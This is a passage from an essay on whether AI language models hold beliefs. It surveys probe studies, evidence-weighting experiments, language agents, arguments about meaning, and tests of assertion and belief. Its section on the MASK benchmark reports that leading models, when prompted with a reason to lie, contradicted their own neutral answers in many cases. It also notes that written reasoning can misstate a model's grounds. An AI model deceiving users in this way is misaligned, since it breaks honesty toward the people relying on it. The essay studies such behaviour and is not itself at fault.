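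*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses puts the probability of heads at 0.5, and so does an observer who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first observer should move to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second only to 22/43, about 0.51, because the second had more evidence.

Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as totals, and then 16 new tosses. They measured *a*, how closely a model's final estimate still followed the old proportion of heads, and *S*, how closely it followed the new one. With *m* new tosses, the weight is

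*w* = *ma*/*S*.

An ideal observer has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* = 16 × 64/16 = 64. The form of the evidence should make no difference.

Whether the tosses were written out or summarised made a large difference to the models' estimates. The 64 tosses had a weight of between 20 and 53 when written out, and between 9 and 151 when summarised. The largest of the nine models, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues also took cases where the two forms had produced nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the estimate based on the summary then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the full list. In a fifth, the estimate based on the full list moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

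The researchers also installed an answer without giving any evidence, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. In two models with 8 billion weights, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of the effect, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. A third model kept the installed answer about as well as it kept an answer based on real tosses.

Li and colleagues think the models store an answer but no count of the evidence for it, and re-estimate the count from the text in their context. In support of this, three models that first reasoned in writing wrote down the totals, then gave the 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67 in either form.

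Li and colleagues tested beliefs about coins, with the evidence given in the prompt. They didn't test edited or fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how firmly a model holds an implanted belief about the Eiffel Tower. Two edited models could both place the tower in Italy and send tourists to Rome, but one might go back to saying Paris after reading a single guidebook, while the other might still say Rome after reading many.

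### A person who has just heard the news

People also fail to revise everything at once. Suppose Marta reads in a newspaper she trusts that engineers have taken the Eiffel Tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome. As Thibodeau says, a person who learns this can immediately answer where the tower is and which tower is in Rome. Yet a few days later, when a friend mentions a weekend in Paris, Marta might tell him to book the tower early. She would be relying on her old belief, as Ben relied on his old route when he headed towards the closed bridge.

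We wouldn't conclude that Marta never believed the article. If her friend said, "Hasn't it moved?", she would correct herself and see that his hotel no longer had a view of the tower. One reminder would correct many such mistakes, because once she thinks of the news, she can combine it with whatever else she knows. Thibodeau found that the edited GPT-2, by contrast, needed a second edit just to produce the name of the tower in Rome.

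Marta also learned the news from a source she can remember, whereas an edit gives the model only the conclusion. Thibodeau compares editing to brain surgery. Training a model on documents is closer to Marta's situation, and models trained that way cite supporting details when someone argues with them. But if the newspaper printed a correction the next morning, Marta would probably immediately abandon her belief that the tower had moved, along with nearly everything she had inferred from it.

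## On what grounds can a belief be attributed to an AI system?

When Marta tells a friend that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome, the friend has little reason to doubt that she believes it. A language model might write the same sentence because it stored the claim during training, because it just read it on a web page, or because a user asked it to play a part. The sentence alone is therefore poor evidence that the model believes anything. Some researchers look for better evidence in the model's activations, and others look at how consistent its answers are across many questions.

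### Four standards for an inner mark of truth

Economists can find out how strongly someone believes something by paying her for her forecast. Under the *Brier score*, a woman who announces a probability *x* of rain receives £1 − (1 − *x*)² if it rains and £1 − *x*² if it doesn't. If her real confidence is *b*, she can expect to receive

1 − *b*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *b*)*x*²

pounds, which is highest when *x* = *b*. Someone who is 70 per cent confident earns 79p on average by announcing 0.7, but only 70p by announcing 1.

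Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal mark of truth, a pattern in the activations by which the model distinguishes sentences it takes to be true from those it takes to be false. The more fully the mark meets four standards, the more reason there is to call it a belief:

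- *Accuracy.* On questions the model should be able to answer, it mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- *Coherence.* If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence makes no difference, and the marks extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity.* The model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject, so a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants.
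- *Use.* The model relies on the mark when it decides what to write.

A researcher can test whether a model uses an internal mark of a statement's truth or falsity by changing the mark and observing the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If the researcher shifts its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that mark.

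Accuracy alone isn't enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had presumably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation that tracks what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one that tracks truth.

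Uniformity is the hardest standard to defend as a condition for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because it makes the mark useful to researchers, and they accept that a model could track truth less uniformly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this in 2023, when the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

None of the four standards requires a stored record. A probe reads the activations that a model produces while it processes a sentence, so the model may have computed the mark of truth only a moment earlier. Nobody supposes that the model stores a separate record of the sentence about Paris and Proust. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complicated sentences worked better in later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates the parts before it combines them. A probe therefore can't distinguish a tacit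 belief from one that the model forms on reading the sentence. If a model could compute internally that 112 is not divisible by 3, the probe might detect a mark of truth even if the model never used that fact for anything else.

### A log of everything a model believes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project, which he calls *thought logging*. A second system would examine a model's computations and keep a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In a game of chess, the log might record that the model wants to win, is 80 per cent confident that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore intends to make that move.

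A log of a system's beliefs could never be complete. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Even if we leave out these disjunctions because nobody is ready to use them, the log for a system that believes there are eight planets would still have to include that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

Chalmers suggests that the log might contain only active attitudes, or only the most important ones, or that users might search it for whatever interests them. A log of active attitudes would omit every belief the model wasn't using at the time, whether stored or tacit. A searchable log could include tacit beliefs, but its designers would need a rule for deciding which unstored answers the model already believed.

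Researchers would at least have an advantage over psychologists, who can ask Cynthia a question for the first time only once. A model without a lasting memory starts each conversation in the same state, so researchers can repeat a question in a new conversation without the earlier asking affecting the answer.

Existing methods are far from providing a general log. In 2024 Feng and colleagues trained one probe to detect people's names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. They could then tell, for example, that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. This method recovers whole propositions, but only of a kind the researchers chose in advance. A model's written reasoning is more open-ended and already in sentences, but it can misstate why the model gave an answer and omit much of what the model relied on.

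### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a model without looking inside it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. For a patient, three prompts asked how likely the disease was, and one asked whether to screen for it. The other 12 asked for a decision under stated conditions:

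- Four set a minimum probability for screening.
- Four gave the cost of missing a case compared with screening a healthy patient.
- Four offered a bet on whether the patient had the disease.

The betting and screening conditions matched. A bet that wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking, on average, if *rp* − (1 − *p*) > 0, where *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease. This means *p* must be above 1/(*r* + 1), which is one third if the bet wins two points. A model should also screen when *p* is above one third if missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

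Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and that the chance *P* of a "yes" to any of the decisions rises with it:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with *β* > 0.

The numbers *α* and *β* determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. For example, if it switches at *z* = 0.2 and *β* is 2, it will recommend screening about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1 and about 88 per cent when *z* is 0.4.

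Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on some cases, then made predictions for new ones. They estimated *z* from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions of decisions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and the predictions of answers accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

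Matching conditions also affected the stronger models more consistently. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. A hospital calculator that worked out a probability and compared it with a threshold would do perfectly on their test. Dennett could reply that we understand the calculator better by looking at its formula than by attributing beliefs to it. A sceptic can't as easily say the same of language models, because nobody can follow billions of weights in the way they can follow a formula. But the test covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what beliefs normally help to explain.

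It also shows little about what the models believed beforehand. Each prompt gave the details of the case and asked the model to reason before answering. A model presumably had no belief about a particular patient until it read the profile, and the 16 prompts may have led it to a similar conclusion each time. In Audi's terms, the results could come from a steady disposition to form a belief. To look for tacit beliefs, researchers could adapt the method by asking for immediate answers to 16 questions that all depend on the number of planets but don't state it.

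### Agents that write down what they believe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems have beliefs under almost every leading theory of belief. Their examples are *language agents*, which combine a language model with files of memories, goals and plans. In 2023 Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its observations as English sentences. The language model scored the memories for importance, picked out the relevant ones, drew general conclusions from them and planned the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like.

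Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare these agents with several accounts of belief:

- *Representationalism.* The agents have beliefs, because the sentences in their files have content and help to cause what they do. Their language of thought is English.
- *Dispositionalism.* They have beliefs on versions such as Stalnaker's. On Schwitzgebel's version, they are at most borderline believers unless they have conscious experiences.
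- *Interpretationism.* They have beliefs, because it would be hard to make sense of all those conversations without mentioning the party.
- *Psychofunctionalism.* This view defines belief by its role in a scientific theory of the human mind. It may exclude the agents, since they work so differently from people.

Whether an agent has beliefs and desires affects whether its life can go well or badly. According to one popular theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want. According to another, some things, including knowledge, are good for a person in themselves, and knowledge normally requires belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the possibility that language agents have wellbeing is serious enough to change how people treat AI systems, though they don't claim to have proved it.

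The files make stored beliefs unusually easy to find. Engineers can check which sentences the program gave to the language model before the agent acted. For the agent, that partly answers Schwitzgebel's question about which of Cynthia's beliefs led her to go to the kitchen, though the model might have relied on only one of the sentences it received.

Even so, the files don't list everything an agent believes. If a file contains the sentence "The party is on 14 February" and the agent tells its guests to bring coats, it seems to believe that the party is in winter, though it may not have written that down anywhere. A sentence in a file also doesn't have to be a belief. If the program never selects it, it has no more effect than the sentence about water and wine in the mind of the man who had lost his faith.

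### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the beliefs and intentions they would need to mean anything by their words. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends to communicate. On their view, the same sentence from a model would have no definite meaning, because the model intends neither.

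Sita doesn't need to think about word meanings as she speaks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* beliefs and intentions, by which they mean information that a speaker encodes without concepts and that shows in her behaviour. They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even these:

- A model breaks text into pieces that are convenient to process, and these often don't match the units that carry meaning.
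- It gives "bat" the same numbers in both senses.
- Networks of the same kind can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in a language model tells it that it is dealing with language.
- Its training rewards it only for predicting the next piece of text.

If they are right, a model has no beliefs about Paris, stored or tacit. At most, it has beliefs about which pieces of text tend to follow which.

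The argument about "bat" is weak because it holds only for the numbers a model first assigns to a word. The attention layers then add information from earlier words, so "bat" can have different activations after "cricket" than after "cave". Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument about prediction too, saying that it confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution favoured people who had more descendants, but people still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped.

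In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that its activations encoded which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the activations to encode a white piece instead of a black one on one square, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

Other philosophers think a model's words could have meaning without any special intention. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false and she knows nothing else about Peano, but she can still talk about him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Models also pick up their words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, because if she gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would not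 be talking about the mathematician.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest instead that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. Anyone who uses "and" correctly will infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and a model can do this too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a simple electronic circuit can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. They also reject comparing a model's output to a photocopy, which is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing, because a model writes new text rather than preserving someone else's.

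In their last argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language that looks exactly like English but whose words mean different things. A model trained on the same texts in that language would end up with the same weights, so the weights can't determine what its words mean. But Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people. On a planet where the seas contain a different liquid that looks and behaves like water, someone with your exact thoughts and habits would use "water" for that liquid. If the content of your beliefs can depend partly on your surroundings, so can the content of a model's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still fairly ask whether text alone connects a model to its surroundings closely enough.

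### Asking the model what it believes

Descartes thought that his neighbours might be unwilling to say what they believed, or might not know. Either could be true of a model.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, defined a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. They gave a model a reason to say something false, such as an instruction to write a misleading press statement, then asked it about the same fact neutrally three times. If the answer was yes or no, they added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers varied, they recorded that the model had no belief. Across 1,500 examples, ten leading models of early 2025 contradicted their own neutral answers in 27 to 63 per cent of cases.

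Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statements had been lies, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers agreed with their classification 84 per cent of the time. This supports the classification, but it doesn't show that the model had noticed itself lying, because it could have answered the factual question again and compared the result with what it had written earlier.

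The second possibility is that a model's sincere report is wrong. Suppose a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely but refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet would gain 0.8 points on average, so Descartes would presumably conclude that the model was less confident than it said. Smolin and Wilder suggest instead that the model has one degree of belief but uses different scales to convert it into a stated probability and into a choice.

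In their experiment, the stated probability predicted the best models' choices well. It had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured above chance. For example, if those answers let a researcher rank 90 per cent of pairs correctly, where chance gives 50 per cent, the stated probability alone would allow at least 86 per cent. Weaker models' reports were significantly less informative.

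However, these models were reporting on patients, not on themselves. If a model uses Evans's method and answers "Do you believe it?" by considering whether the claim is true, it may, like a person, report a belief that it formed only when asked.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models understand the connection between saying something and believing it. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," a kind the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s. This sentence could be true, since it often rains without someone knowing, but it would be absurd to assert. Twelve models judged whether it made sense for a fictional speaker to say such things. Overall, the models judged these sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do.

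The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When she was only reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, they accepted it more often, on average by 53 percentage points if they reasoned first and 40 if they didn't.

But the models seemed to apply the rule without working it out from Robin's state of mind. In one situation, Robin's evidence showed that something was true, but she believed it was false. Most of the models ruled out her saying "It is true, but I don't believe that" in this situation. When told that she had said this, they still did not rule out that she was in that situation. Several models also mentioned Moore by name in most of their reasoning.

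A model can understand the rule and still make statements that break it. A chatbot that tells a user that Paris is the capital of France and then says it has no beliefs comes close to asserting one of Moore's sentences. If it does have beliefs, its denial makes them unrecognised. Its developers may have trained it to deny having any.

Some evidence suggests that models can report facts about themselves that they didn't read anywhere. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, could describe the habit even though the training text never did. The models wouldn't have learned this by Evans's method, since thinking about the options doesn't reveal which kind one tends to choose. But a habit of taking risks is not a belief, and the models might not report their beliefs as well.

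### The weights, a conversation or a character

Saying that "a model" believes something leaves open what exactly has the belief. It could be the weights, which are the same in every conversation, or the weights together with the text of a single conversation so far. Smolin and Wilder also mention the view that the believer is something in between, such as the model while it is playing a particular character.

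Smolin and Wilder tested how much a conversation matters by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each subject. For each case, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and gave five separate probabilities after each one. About half the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict a model's decisions better from other answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning also helped.

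It is natural to attribute some beliefs to a model's weights and others to a particular conversation. If a model says in every conversation that Paris is the capital of France, we learn nothing by attributing the belief to one of them. But if the model concludes during a game that a particular player is the werewolf, it may have concluded the opposite in another conversation, and it would be misleading to attribute both beliefs to the weights.

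The same point applies to files in Smallville. Its agents all used the same language model, GPT-3.5, but only some of them knew about the party at first. The differences in their beliefs must have come from their files, so presumably the whole agent holds those beliefs.

It is harder to attribute beliefs to a model that is playing a character. A model playing a medieval astronomer may say that the Sun goes round the Earth, then correct this when the user ends the game. The simplest description is that the model was pretending. But a company may train a model to play one helpful assistant in millions of conversations. If the assistant's answers are consistent and the model seldom leaves the role, there is less reason to look for separate beliefs that the model "really" holds.

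### Otto's notebook

Along with Inga's walk to the museum, Clark and Chalmers describe the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is essential.

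By these standards, a Smallville agent's saved memories are good candidates for stored beliefs, because the agent wrote them itself and its program consults them whenever it plans. A web page that a chatbot finds by searching is a poor candidate, because the chatbot has never accepted its contents and may have good reason to distrust them. If web pages counted, any chatbot with a search engine would already believe nearly everything on the web, including claims that contradict each other.

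Many companies connect a chatbot to their own documents, and a program adds the relevant passages to each question. This is like giving Otto a notebook that somebody else has filled in. The notebook is always available and he may trust it completely, but he has never read most of it. On Clark and Chalmers's account, whether he already believes what it contains depends on whether belief requires him to have accepted the entries in the past.

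Someone can also have information in a notebook without being ready to use what follows from it. Suppose a friend mentions a good café on 54th Street. Inga might realise at once that it is near the museum. Otto misses the connection because nobody has mentioned the museum, so he has no reason to open his notebook. The same can happen to an agent that searches its notes for words like those in the question. If asked which week in February the town hall will be busy, it may miss a note that mentions only a Valentine's party.

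### Five answers compared

Suppose a user asks a chatbot five questions and gets a correct answer to the first four:

- It recalls that Paris is the capital of France.
- It immediately infers that there are fewer than 900 planets in the Solar System.
- It solves a hard logic problem after several pages of written reasoning.
- It looks up the date of a meeting, either in notes it saved earlier or on a website.
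- It answers "yes" or "no" to a question about history, depending on the wording.

The table shows whether, on each view, the chatbot believed the answer before the user asked. The chatbot here means the whole system, including any saved notes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer "no" throughout. Schwitzgebel would change each "yes" under dispositionalism to "borderline" unless the chatbot had conscious experiences. His category of in-between belief seems to fit the unstable answer best, and Chalmers suggests treating such cases similarly.

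| Answer | Representationalism | Dispositionalism | Interpretationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | Yes, if it has a record that it can use in reasoning and action. | Yes, if it also acts and reasons as if Paris were the capital. | Yes, if the belief helps to predict what it does. |
| **Quickly inferred** | Yes, tacitly, if the answer follows easily from a stored belief. A theorist who requires a record for every belief would say no. | Yes, if it is ready to use the answer wherever it matters. | Yes, since it behaves like someone who believes this. |
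| **Reached after long written reasoning** | No. It forms the belief when it finishes. | No. It had only a disposition to form the belief. | No. A believer would not have needed the reasoning. |
| **Looked up** | Yes for its own notes, if they count as part of its memory. No for the website. | Yes for notes that it checks whenever they matter. No for the website. | Yes for notes that reliably guide what it does. No for the website, since it had to find out. |
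| **Unstable across wordings** | Unclear. It may have conflicting records, or none. | In between, because it has only some of the right dispositions. | No single belief, though one may fit its behaviour under each wording. |
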